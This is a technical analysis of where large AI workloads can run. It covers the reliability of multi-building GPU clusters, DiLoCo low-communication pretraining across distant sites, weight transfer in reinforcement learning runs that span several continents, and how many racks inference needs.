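*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings work as one machine. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase and plans to reach about 1 million GPUs. Goodput, the share of time in which a run makes useful progress, was over 85% in pretraining and over 90% in reinforcement learning for the Muse Wonder models. So even on one campus, pretraining lost up to 15% of its time, about three times as much as Epoch AI's design would lose to synchronization.

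Much of that loss comes from interruptions. During these runs, Meta had about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, and later fixes raised the figure to over 54,000, or about six years for a single GPU. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour, and one on a million GPUs about every three minutes. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) explains that large runs are so troublesome because their GPUs are often among the first produced, the processors and network cards around them are new too, and rare faults that testing missed appear once training starts at scale.

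The Muse runs spanned more than one building, but all at New Albany, according to Meta. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes a petabit-scale network layer that Meta is building for clusters with several sites, and regional networks for longer distances. The petabit-scale layer has the kind of bandwidth that Epoch AI's design calls for. This shows Meta is preparing to train across sites, but it isn't evidence that Meta has already trained a Muse model that way.

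Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 1,000 km apart. According to Epoch AI, the company wants a network for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud business). It isn't publicly known whether any single pretraining run has used both campuses at once.

Google has gone further in public, but only with small models. It split the training of Gemini 2.5 across buildings with data parallelism, and Epoch AI suspects that it used two to four buildings near each other. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the run used 20 to 200 MW, with 40 MW as the central value. A medium site could have supplied that much, so the run is weak evidence on whether a gigawatt run can span distant sites. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* suggests that Google could connect its Ohio sites with those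 in Iowa and Nebraska to put several gigawatts behind one model, but it doesn't report such a run. The only Google run known to have spanned distant regions was a test of a 12-billion-parameter model, which used a different training method.

Other companies have tested long links with ordinary data parallelism. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training* reports that NVIDIA ran a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 km apart at over 96% of its normal speed. That is good evidence that distance alone needn't slow a run much, though two sites are easier to coordinate than 23. The network company DriveNets says in *Scale-across AI* that its equipment joined two datacenters 83 km apart into one cluster for WhiteFiber, a cloud provider.

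*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single datacenters, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Everything so far assumes that the sites exchange gradients after every batch. Low-communication training drops that assumption. The best-known method is Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication:

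1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of batches, H, using an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights.
6. Every site copies the new shared weights and begins again.

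If θ is the old set of shared weights, θₘ is site m's new set and M is the number of sites, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ). For example, if one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is 0.08. Subtracting Δ from the old weight gives 0.92, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, the update takes it below 0.92. In the DiLoCo experiments, using momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

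Exchanging weights every H batches cuts the total traffic by a factor of H. But the sites' copies of the model can diverge between exchanges, and more so with a larger H. Averaging their changes may then give a worse model than if the sites had exchanged updates after every batch.

Basic DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so the link must handle a large burst of data and then sits idle. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. But every site still has to wait for the slowest one.

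### The newest version of DiLoCo

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that last constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, waiting briefly for others if there is time. It merges the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends back the result. If a learner fails, the others keep training.

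In the main experiments, the model was split into 24 fragments, with one exchanged at each training step and two steps allowed for the transfer. In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model on eight sites with one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gbps to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps with the exchanged numbers compressed from 16 bits to 4. In a separate test, 4-bit compression increased the model's error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit compression increased it by 32%.

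The next table compares average benchmark scores for data parallelism (DP) and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. Higher is better.

| Model and training data | Text, DP | Text, DiLoCo | Images, DP | Images, DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
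| 2 billion, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well and that DiLoCo does relatively better as scale increases, as a 2025 study of its scaling laws also found. The text scores support this. The image scores support it less clearly, since DiLoCo is behind at all three sizes in the short runs and level or ahead only in the two long ones. DiLoCo's better results in the long runs are encouraging for frontier models, which train on far more data than any of the models tested here.

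The number of sites may matter too. With 16 learners instead of eight, the average image score of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 37.6 to 33.6, while its text score hardly changed. The researchers expect this drop to be smaller with larger models and longer runs. Until someone shows that, results from eight learners are weak evidence of how well a run across dozens of medium sites would work.

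The method has also worked over real distances. In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran about as fast as with all the learners in one datacenter. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. That comparison favors DiLoCo, as the researchers acknowledge, because a company that planned to use data parallelism would have arranged for much more bandwidth.

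Two further experiments bear on whether medium sites could help with pretraining. In one, learners on two generations of Google's chips trained a model about as well without waiting for the slowest as when they all waited, so sites built years apart could join the same run. In the other, extra learners came and went during training, as they might at sites that have spare chips only at night. Using four times the usual number of learners for half of the computation cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism with the same extra chips.

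### A reason to use DiLoCo on one campus

Companies may adopt DiLoCo for its reliability even if they have no plans to spread training across sites. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, data parallelism that could drop broken machines had a goodput of 58%, while eight independent learners reached 88%.

Meta's chips, however, are interrupted much less than once a year each, at one interruption per 54,000 GPU hours. At that rate, a million GPUs would have about as many interruptions as 160,000 of the simulated chips. For 150,000 chips, the simulation gives 88% for data parallelism and 98% for eight learners. If Meta's interruptions are comparable to the simulated failures, DiLoCo would make a million-GPU campus about 11% more productive.

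That is a substantial gain on a campus costing tens of billions of dollars. Once a company has divided a run into independent learners to improve reliability, moving some of them to another site costs little extra. Large campuses could therefore become less necessary.

### Two long-distance tests from 2026

Two tests from 2026 gave opposite results. Core Automation, an AI company, trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters across sites 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, connected at 25 Gbps. The model did about 1% better than the company's baseline in bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (lower is better).

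The other test, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026), used DiLoCo to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model across three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. The model's perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training in one place. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is proportional to bits per byte when the text and tokens are the same, so this is about 6% more bits per byte.

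| | Core Automation | Palanciyan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | About 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Greatest distance | 14,500 km | 7,400 km |
| Size of one set of weights | 64 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Bits per byte compared with baseline | About 1% lower | About 6% higher |

Core Automation's link was too slow for it to train in the standard way. At 2 bytes each, 32 billion weights are 64 GB, or 512 gigabits, which takes about 20 seconds to send at 25 Gbps. The distance adds less than a tenth of a second. If a run stopped to exchange weights after every five-second batch, its chips would be idle 80% of the time. To keep the waiting below 5%, it would have to train for nearly seven minutes between exchanges, unless it compressed the weights or sent them while training continued.

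Distance can't explain Core Automation's better score, because sending weights around the world doesn't improve a model. Something else must have differed from the baseline, or the difference was chance. Palanciyan and colleagues describe an example in an earlier system called Photon, which also beat its centralized baseline but took about eight times as many optimizer steps on the same amount of text. Core Automation's result therefore suggests that distance did no serious harm at 32 billion parameters, but it isn't good evidence that low-communication training produces better models.

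The supercomputer experiment avoided Photon's problem by giving both versions the same number of steps, the same data and the same combined batch size. But the model was tiny and trained on only about 4 billion tokens, and DiLoCo tends to do worst in short runs like this. The settings also mattered a lot. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, improved the centralized model's perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, a gain more than half the size of the gap between the two methods. Two of the three machines, LUMI and Frontier, dropped out, and Snellius finished the run alone.

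The experiment's timings are more useful. Each round of exchanging and saving weights took about 110 seconds, whether the participants had trained for 100 steps or 2,000 since the last one. That was 32% of the total time when they exchanged weights every 100 steps, but only 3% when they did so every 2,000. Palanciyan and colleagues ran both participants on LUMI, so the delay came mostly from software and ordinary connections, and very little from distance. They describe the value of such training as "operational rather than competitive", because it lets researchers combine computing time that they could not otherwise use together.

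Neither test comes close to frontier scale. Epoch AI's imagined model has over 2,000 times as many parameters as Core Automation's, and sending its weights once at 25 Gbps would take about 13 hours. Faster links would fix this fairly cheaply. If each site exchanged one of 24 fragments per 4.8-second step, as in Google DeepMind's experiments, it would need about 10 terabits per second. One fiber pair in Epoch AI's design can carry five times that, and the design has about 120 pairs. A company could probably rent that much capacity on existing routes instead of laying its own fiber.

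Model quality is the bigger uncertainty. Google DeepMind's largest comparison, which used a 5-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations, while Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶. In 2026, Lidin and colleagues pretrained a larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, over the internet, but it is still small by frontier standards. A company that trained its next flagship model this way would be relying on results from runs thousands of times smaller. With enough fiber, it could avoid that risk by using ordinary data parallelism, which gives the same updates wherever the chips are.

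## Working out where reinforcement learning can run

Companies already run reinforcement learning (RL) across continents, keeping the trainer in one place and generating rollouts wherever they can rent chips. Only the trainer might still need a very large site, and the size would depend on the trainer's share of the work.

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, judges that on balance RL now uses more compute than pretraining. His example is Beam, a model that the company Reflection pretrained on 6,144 GB300 GPUs (the successor to the GB200) for under four weeks. Reflection then spent four weeks on RL with about 10,500 GPUs and generated over 100 million rollouts. RL therefore took at least 63% of the GPU time of these two stages.

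Beam's RL used 10,500 GPUs, which need roughly 30 MW at Epoch AI's figure of 196 kW per rack, so all of it could have run in a medium site. Lambert says big RL runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time. The largest companies probably use far more, since Meta trained its Muse models on a campus with hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

### What travels in each cycle

One cycle of RL goes like this:

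1. The trainer publishes new weights, and the chips that generate rollouts load them.
2. Those chips run many copies of the model, each working on a task. In a programming task, the model writes commands, and an ordinary computer runs them and returns the output.
3. A grader scores each finished attempt.
4. The trainer receives the attempts with their scores, works out how to make the better ones more likely, and updates the weights.

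The weights sent to the clusters that generate rollouts are much bigger than the data that comes back. Suppose a company trains a trillion-parameter model at Beam's pace and updates the weights after every 10,000 rollouts, or about every four minutes. At one byte per parameter, each cluster must receive a terabyte every four minutes, an average of 33 Gbps. In the other direction, the trainer receives about 41 rollouts per second. If each rollout has 100,000 tokens, at 8 bytes per token (for the token itself and the probability the model gave it), they take only 0.3 Gbps, and the scores add almost nothing.

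The computers that run the model's commands can be in yet another place, because they exchange only short messages with the model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model's RL run, which used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four.

### Learning from old weights

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for a whole batch of rollouts, and the chips that generate rollouts then wait for new weights. This wastes a lot of time when some tasks take much longer than others. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, warns that a few slow rollouts can leave hundreds of GPUs idle. The libraries have converged on asynchronous training, in which separate groups of chips generate rollouts and train at the same time, with a buffer of finished rollouts between them.

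The drawback is that rollouts can become stale, because the trainer may update the weights several times after a rollout begins and before using it. A stale rollout shows what an older version of the model would do, so it is a less reliable guide to improving the current one.

*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple estimate of staleness. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

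staleness in steps ≈ rollouts in progress ÷ rollouts used per update

With 40,000 rollouts in progress and 10,000 used per training step, the typical rollout is about four steps old, even if every chip is in the same building. Sending weights to distant clusters adds only a little to this. If delivery takes four minutes and each training step also takes four minutes, distance adds one step.

While developing the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Prime Intellect, which trains models on scattered machines, tested how much staleness matters. Runs that used rollouts up to four steps old did as well as synchronous ones. The limit depends on the algorithm. According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which summarizes a talk by Cognition's head of research, Cognition's early algorithms tolerated almost no staleness, but later ones tolerated enough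 to keep all the rollout chips busy. By March 2026, Baronio and colleagues felt able to ignore staleness when deciding how to divide their GPUs.

Developers use several corrections:

- **Importance sampling** multiplies a rollout's influence by the ratio between the probability that the current model would produce it and the probability under the model that did. Attempts that the current model would rarely make then count for less.
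- **Updates during rollouts** let chips switch to new weights in the middle of an attempt. The later tokens are then fresher than the earlier ones.
- **Router replay** is for models made up of experts. Small rounding differences can make the trainer choose different experts from the ones that produced the rollout, so the rollout chips record their choices and the trainer reuses them.

Router replay corrects a mismatch that would exist even within a single building, because the rollout chips and the trainer use different software and often different number formats. But it greatly increases the data that long-distance RL has to send back to the trainer. In a model with 60 expert layers and eight experts per token in each, every token comes with 480 recorded choices, or about a kilobyte at two bytes per choice. That is over 100 times as much data as the token and its probability. In the example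 above, the traffic back to the trainer would rise from 0.3 to about 32 Gbps, as much as sending every cluster the full weights. A 100 Gbps link could still carry it, and compression would help.

### Sending a trillion weights

A trillion parameters at one byte each come to 8 terabits, which take 80 seconds to send at 100 Gbps and 8 seconds at 1 terabit per second (Tbps). Transfers within a cluster are faster. hapticpaper's *Weight Transfer for RL Post-Training in under 2 seconds* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity moved the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, from 256 training GPUs to 128 other GPUs in about 1.3 seconds.

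The delay wastes the most chip time when all work stops until the new weights arrive, which LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes as the usual problem in large RL systems. Adding an 80-second stop to a four-minute cycle would leave the chips idle for a quarter of the time. Developers can avoid most of this idle time by sending the new weights in the background while the chips keep generating with the old ones, then pausing only to swap them.

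They can also send much less data, because most weights, once rounded for storage, are the same from one step to the next. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why. Rollout chips often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. A typical weight is about 0.019, and the next value bf16 can represent is about 0.00012 away. At a common RL learning rate, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it usually rounds to the same number as before.

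The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small movements add up. A weight that moved steadily in one direction would reach the next bf16 value after about 40 steps, so roughly 2.5% of such weights would change at each step. The measured fractions are a little lower, as expected if many weights move back and forth. Hugging Face cites a study by Mihai and Belilovsky of five models with up to 7 billion parameters. On average, about 99% of weights stayed the same at each step, and never less than 98%.

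Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives a measurement at a more relevant scale. For a checkpoint of 1,024 gibibytes (about 1.1 terabytes), the average update was 20.3 gibibytes, or 1.98% of the full size. The next table uses 2%. Its last two rows are for the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design.

| What the trainer sends | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 1 Tbps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
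| 1 trillion weights, all | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 trillion weights, changed only | 16 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 72 trillion weights, all | 16 hours | 96 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 72 trillion weights, changed only | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |

Reinforcement learning across sites would need only an ordinary leased line even for the 72-trillion-parameter model, while pretraining it across sites would need petabits per second. Sending only the changed weights wouldn't help pretraining much, because its learning rates are tens of times higher and most weights would change at every step.

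Real systems take longer than the times in the table, since they also have to find the changes, compress them, store them and rebuild the model at the other end. Fireworks AI says that a new version reaches clusters around the world in "a few minutes", and that the swap itself takes well under a minute. It also sends a full copy periodically, so the total saving over 50 steps is about 94%. Fireworks AI sells this service, so it has a reason to play down the difficulties, but Cursor, one of its customers, reports even smaller updates.

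For some purposes, developers can shrink the transfer further by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) puts the smallest adapters at a few megabytes. Cursor and Fireworks AI's figures are more relevant to frontier training because they come from runs that could change every weight.

### Runs that already span continents

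Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. After every step, each part of the trainer compared its new weights with the last ones it had sent and uploaded the difference to shared cloud storage. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, these differences compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". Fireworks AI ran rollout clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster downloaded the differences and rebuilt the model, so it didn't need a direct connection to the trainer.

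Cognition used a similar design for SWE-1.7. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters on three continents that received new weights through shared storage. According to ZenML's summary, the trainer was in the United States and the run spanned four countries. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), a talk abstract from the cloud company's conference, confirms that Cognition compressed the updates it sent between datacenters.

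Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the smallest of the three models but used the least reliable hardware. The company separated rollouts, training and weight distribution so that it could use unreliable machines on ordinary connections, and it distributed the weights through a tree of servers.

| Model | Parameters | Where it trained | How weights travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Three GPU regions, with rollouts in the US and Europe | Changes only, through cloud storage |
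| SWE-1.7 | About 1 trillion | US, Canada, Malaysia and Australia | Compressed updates, through cloud storage |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Scattered machines | Through a tree of servers |

These runs produced good models. SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 1.1 Main, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, the model Cognition started from. This rules out serious harm from distance, though nobody repeated the run in one building to measure the effect. Cognition then built on the same system to train SWE-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a score of 50.0%, against 53.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The RL system therefore works for models close to the frontier, though all of Cognition's gains built on Moonshot's pretraining.

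Cognition used chips in four countries because, ZenML reports, it struggled to get large blocks in one place at short notice and found it easier to combine smaller ones. This partly supports the medium-site forecast, since it shows that a company can assemble a large RL run from smaller blocks. But, as with 25 MW leases, Cognition's blocks could all have been small parts of much larger campuses.

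### How big the trainer has to be

*Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) recommends keeping the trainer on a fast network and moving only rollouts to wherever GPUs are available. Fireworks AI likewise says the trainer needs "dense, tightly coupled hardware". The size of the largest site in such a run therefore depends on how the chips divide between training and rollouts.

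Baronio and colleagues work this out by treating the run as a pipeline with two stages. The slower stage sets the pace, so the best division makes both take the same time. It depends on two numbers:

- s is how many tokens per second a training GPU processes, divided by how many a rollout GPU generates.
- r is the number of new input tokens in a rollout, such as the contents of files the model opens, divided by the number of tokens the model writes.

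The trainer has to process both kinds of token, so for every token the model writes, it processes 1 + r. The two stages match when:

training GPUs ÷ rollout GPUs = (1 + r) ÷ s

For example, if a training GPU handles five times as many tokens per second as a rollout GPU generates, and the model reads as many tokens as it writes, the ratio is 2 ÷ 5. The trainer then gets two GPUs for every five that generate rollouts, or 29% of the total. The table gives the trainer's share for other values.

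| Training speed relative to generation (s) | Trainer's share if r = 1 | Trainer's share if r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | 9% | 20% |

Baronio and colleagues don't publish Cognition's own speeds, but comparing how training and generation use a chip narrows the range of s. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. Generation uses the chip much less efficiently, though, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip spends most of its time moving weights and stored context through memory. If training performs 15 times as many useful operations per second, s is 15 / 3, or 5. Waiting for commands to finish slows generation further and raises s, while coding agents that read long files raise r, which pushes the share back up.

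A trainer share of 20 to 50% seems a reasonable rough working estimate, though the few hardware figures available don't settle it. For instance, Perplexity's transfer test used twice as many GPUs for training as for rollouts, but a test of transfer speeds doesn't need to balance the two.

If the trainer uses 29% of an RL run's power, a 100 MW trainer can support a run of about 350 MW, and the trainer doesn't need a gigawatt until the whole run reaches 3.5 GW. At 50%, those figures drop to 200 MW and 2 GW. Beam's trainer would have needed only 9 to 15 MW at these shares.

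A trainer needs far fewer GPUs just to hold the model in memory. Applied Compute, a company that does RL on Kimi K3, says a full training checkpoint for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model is around 28 terabytes. That would fit in the memory of about 150 B200 GPUs, or roughly two racks, before allowing for working space. So trainers are large because they have to keep up with the rollouts, and a company that accepted slower training could use a smaller one.

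### Would one campus still be better?

Epoch AI's reasons for preferring one campus apply less strongly to RL than to pretraining. When a distant rollout cluster fails, the trainer receives fewer rollouts but doesn't have to stop. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes many partial or full outages in the systems that generated rollouts, none of which brought down the training job. Pan and colleagues also say that hardware failures never stalled SWE-1.7's run.

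The trainer itself remains fragile. *Cognition Scales AI Agent Infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) quotes an interview in which Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, said, "If just one replica goes down, the whole training run goes down." This seems to conflict with his colleagues' account, unless he meant copies of the model inside the trainer, which have to wait for one another. He wants 99.99% reliability. Splitting the trainer across sites would make that harder to reach, but spreading rollouts over more sites wouldn't.

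Scheduling is still more work with several sites. Cursor had to build a global service to assign tasks, monitor the health of machines and save unfinished rollouts so that a failure wouldn't lose them. Much of this would be useful on a campus too, and smaller companies no longer have to build all of it. Fireworks AI offers distributed rollouts as a service, and Hugging Face has released free software that sends only the weights that have changed. In Hugging Face's demonstration with a small model, updating the weights took 9.4 seconds, and generation paused for 1.1 seconds of that time.

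A better argument for one campus is that chips there can switch roles. If rollouts become the bottleneck, the operator can move GPUs from training to generating rollouts, and back when the balance changes. A GPU on another continent can't usefully join the trainer.

The value of switching depends on whether the company would otherwise give the trainer too many chips or too few. If it gives the trainer 29% of the chips and the best share turns out to be 17%, the run is short of rollouts and goes at 86% of its best speed. If it gives the trainer 17% and the best share is 29%, the run goes at only 58%. It is therefore safer to make the trainer's site too big and use any surplus chips there for rollouts. This gives the company most of the benefit of switching without putting everything on one campus.

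The balance between generation and training chips may also drift less than expected. During the training of SWE-1.6, the model's average thinking roughly doubled, from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Longer rollouts mean more work for both groups of chips, so length drops out of the formula. Length matters only indirectly, for example if longer contexts slow generation more than training.

The strongest reason to expect large sites is that the trainer grows with the run. A bigger model increases the compute needed for rollouts and training by about the same factor, so the trainer can keep the same share of the run and still need more power. Better software can delay this. Cognition reports similar throughput for SWE-2 and SWE-1.7, even though SWE-2 has almost three times as many parameters, and this is partly because it used number formats with fewer bits. But if a company devotes 10 GW to RL, a trainer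 with 29% of the chips takes 2.9 GW, which is well within the range of a gigawatt campus.

Even that trainer could span several sites using the pretraining methods already described. RL makes this easier because its updates can be minutes apart. If updates were four minutes apart, sending a trillion 16-bit gradient values at 1 Tbps would take 16 seconds, or about 7% of the cycle. A slightly faster link would pass Epoch AI's 5% test.

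Most companies that need a multi-gigawatt trainer will probably have a pretraining campus to put it on anyway. The other 7.1 GW can go to any sites where the model runs efficiently.

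## Working out what size of site inference needs

Inference sets almost no minimum size for a site. One rack, which needs about 0.2 MW of site capacity, can hold a model with trillions of parameters and serve thousands of requests at once, at close to the lowest cost per token its chips allow. But a gigawatt campus runs the same racks equally well, so inference doesn't require small sites either.

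### The smallest useful unit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the most useful public example is Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, but inference needs only the weights, and Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits each. AMD (2026) puts their total size at about 1.56 terabytes.

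A running copy also needs memory for every request it is working on. It saves intermediate results for each token in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), K3 needs about 27 kilobytes for each token, plus a fixed block of 54 megabytes per request on each of eight GPUs. A request with 100,000 tokens of context therefore takes about 3.1 gigabytes (GB), if the GPUs split the per-token data rather than each keeping a full copy.

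A GB200 NVL72 rack has about 14 terabytes of GPU memory. The weights leave roughly 12 terabytes free, enough for nearly 4,000 requests of that length. Serving software also needs working space and often duplicates some weights, so 2,000 is a safer figure.

A copy of K3 can run on less than a rack. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, gives the minimum as 16 B200 or GB200 GPUs, or eight of the newer B300s, on which the model barely fits. Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked chips, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack.

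The table shows how many copies fit at each site size. The last row is for the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. At K3's ratio of bytes to parameters, that model's weights would take 40 terabytes, so five racks would hold them with room for stored context.

| One copy runs on | Copies at 25 MW | Copies at 100 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 GPUs (minimum for K3) | 520 | 2,040 |
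| One rack | 130 | 510 |
| Five racks (72 trillion parameters) | 26 | 102 |

With one copy of the model per rack and 2,000 requests per copy, a 100 MW site could hold about a million requests at once, before setting aside chips to read prompts. That is far more than the tens of thousands of AI instances that Patel and Dean imagine at a medium site.

As in training, each copy of the model has to stay in one place, because its chips exchange data in every layer. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) describes simulations of K3 in 192 arrangements of chips and networks. Communication between chips took 89% of the time on average, and the slowest arrangement took about 16 times as long as the fastest. The average counts good and bad arrangements equally, so a well-designed system should spend a smaller share of its time on communication.

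### How far batching lowers the cost

To write one token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. If they work on many requests together, one reading of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses this as a formula for a model that uses all its weights for every token:

GPU time per token = the larger of:

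- bytes of weights ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)
- 2 × parameters ÷ computing speed

Here the batch size is the number of requests that share each reading. A larger batch shrinks the first term but not the second, so the saving stops when the two are equal:

batch size = bytes per parameter × computing speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

A B200 does 5 petaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision and reads about 8 terabytes per second from memory, so with one byte per parameter, the saving from batching stops growing at roughly 310 requests. Larger batches only make users wait longer, so Erdil recommends sending the extra requests to another copy of the model.

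K3 benefits from much larger batches because it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The tokens in a large batch together use nearly all the experts, so the chips read 1.56 terabytes of weights but do only the arithmetic of a much smaller model for each token. The same calculation gives a batch of about 4,700 requests.

Long contexts make the saving from batching level off sooner, because each request has its own stored context that other requests can't share. The next table estimates how much data K3's chips move to and from memory for each token they generate. It divides the weights among the requests and adds each request's context, counting the fixed block twice because the model reads and rewrites it at every token.

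| Requests sharing a copy | 10,000 tokens of context | 100,000 tokens of context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 7.4 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 500 | 4.3 GB | 6.7 GB |
| 1,000 | 2.7 GB | 5.1 GB |
| 2,000 | 1.9 GB | 4.3 GB |
| 4,000 | 1.5 GB | 4.0 GB |

For long requests, increasing the batch from 250 to 2,000 requests cuts the traffic by more than half, but doubling it to 4,000 saves only 9%. Short requests keep benefiting from larger batches, but 4,700 of them need only about 3.3 terabytes of stored context, which fits easily in a rack. So a company gets nearly all the savings from batching with one rack per copy of the model, or a few racks for a much bigger model.

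Measured speeds suggest that serving people one at a time could cost around 100 times as much as serving many at once. With 16 GB300 GPUs working for a single user, vLLM gets 370 tokens per second, or 23 per GPU. LMSYS reports 2,633 per GPU in a system set up for many users. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ.

A customer who wants faster answers and will pay for them doesn't need a large site either. When a copy of the model is split across more GPUs, each one reads fewer weights, but they spend longer exchanging results. By Erdil's formula, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 16-bit weights answers fastest on about 26 H100s.

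### Reading prompts and writing answers

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and speed is limited mainly by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and speed is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. Large operators now commonly run the two stages on separate groups of chips, and some companies design chips for just one stage. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX is for prefill, and Groq's chips suit decode.

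After prefill, the stored context has to move to the chips that will write the answer. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University worked out the bandwidth this takes:

bandwidth = number of copies × stored context per request ÷ time to read the prompt

Eight H200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with ordinary attention, produce about 60 Gbps of stored context when they read 32,000-token prompts. A group of 512 GPUs would need 3.8 Tbps of bandwidth, which in practice means keeping both stages in one datacenter. Newer designs store much less. Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model in which most layers keep only a fixed-size memory, would need about 170 Gbps for the same group. With 128,000-token prompts, 10,000 GPUs would need only 1.8 Tbps, because reading time grows faster than the stored context.

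The researchers then tested a trillion-parameter model, sending long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips. This setup handled 54% more requests than a system with one type of chip, but only about 15% more at equal cost, so most of the gain came from spending more on hardware. A company with the right chips in different places can split the two stages between datacenters, but it has little reason to build sites for that purpose. Both stages together need only a few racks, so they fit in a small site.

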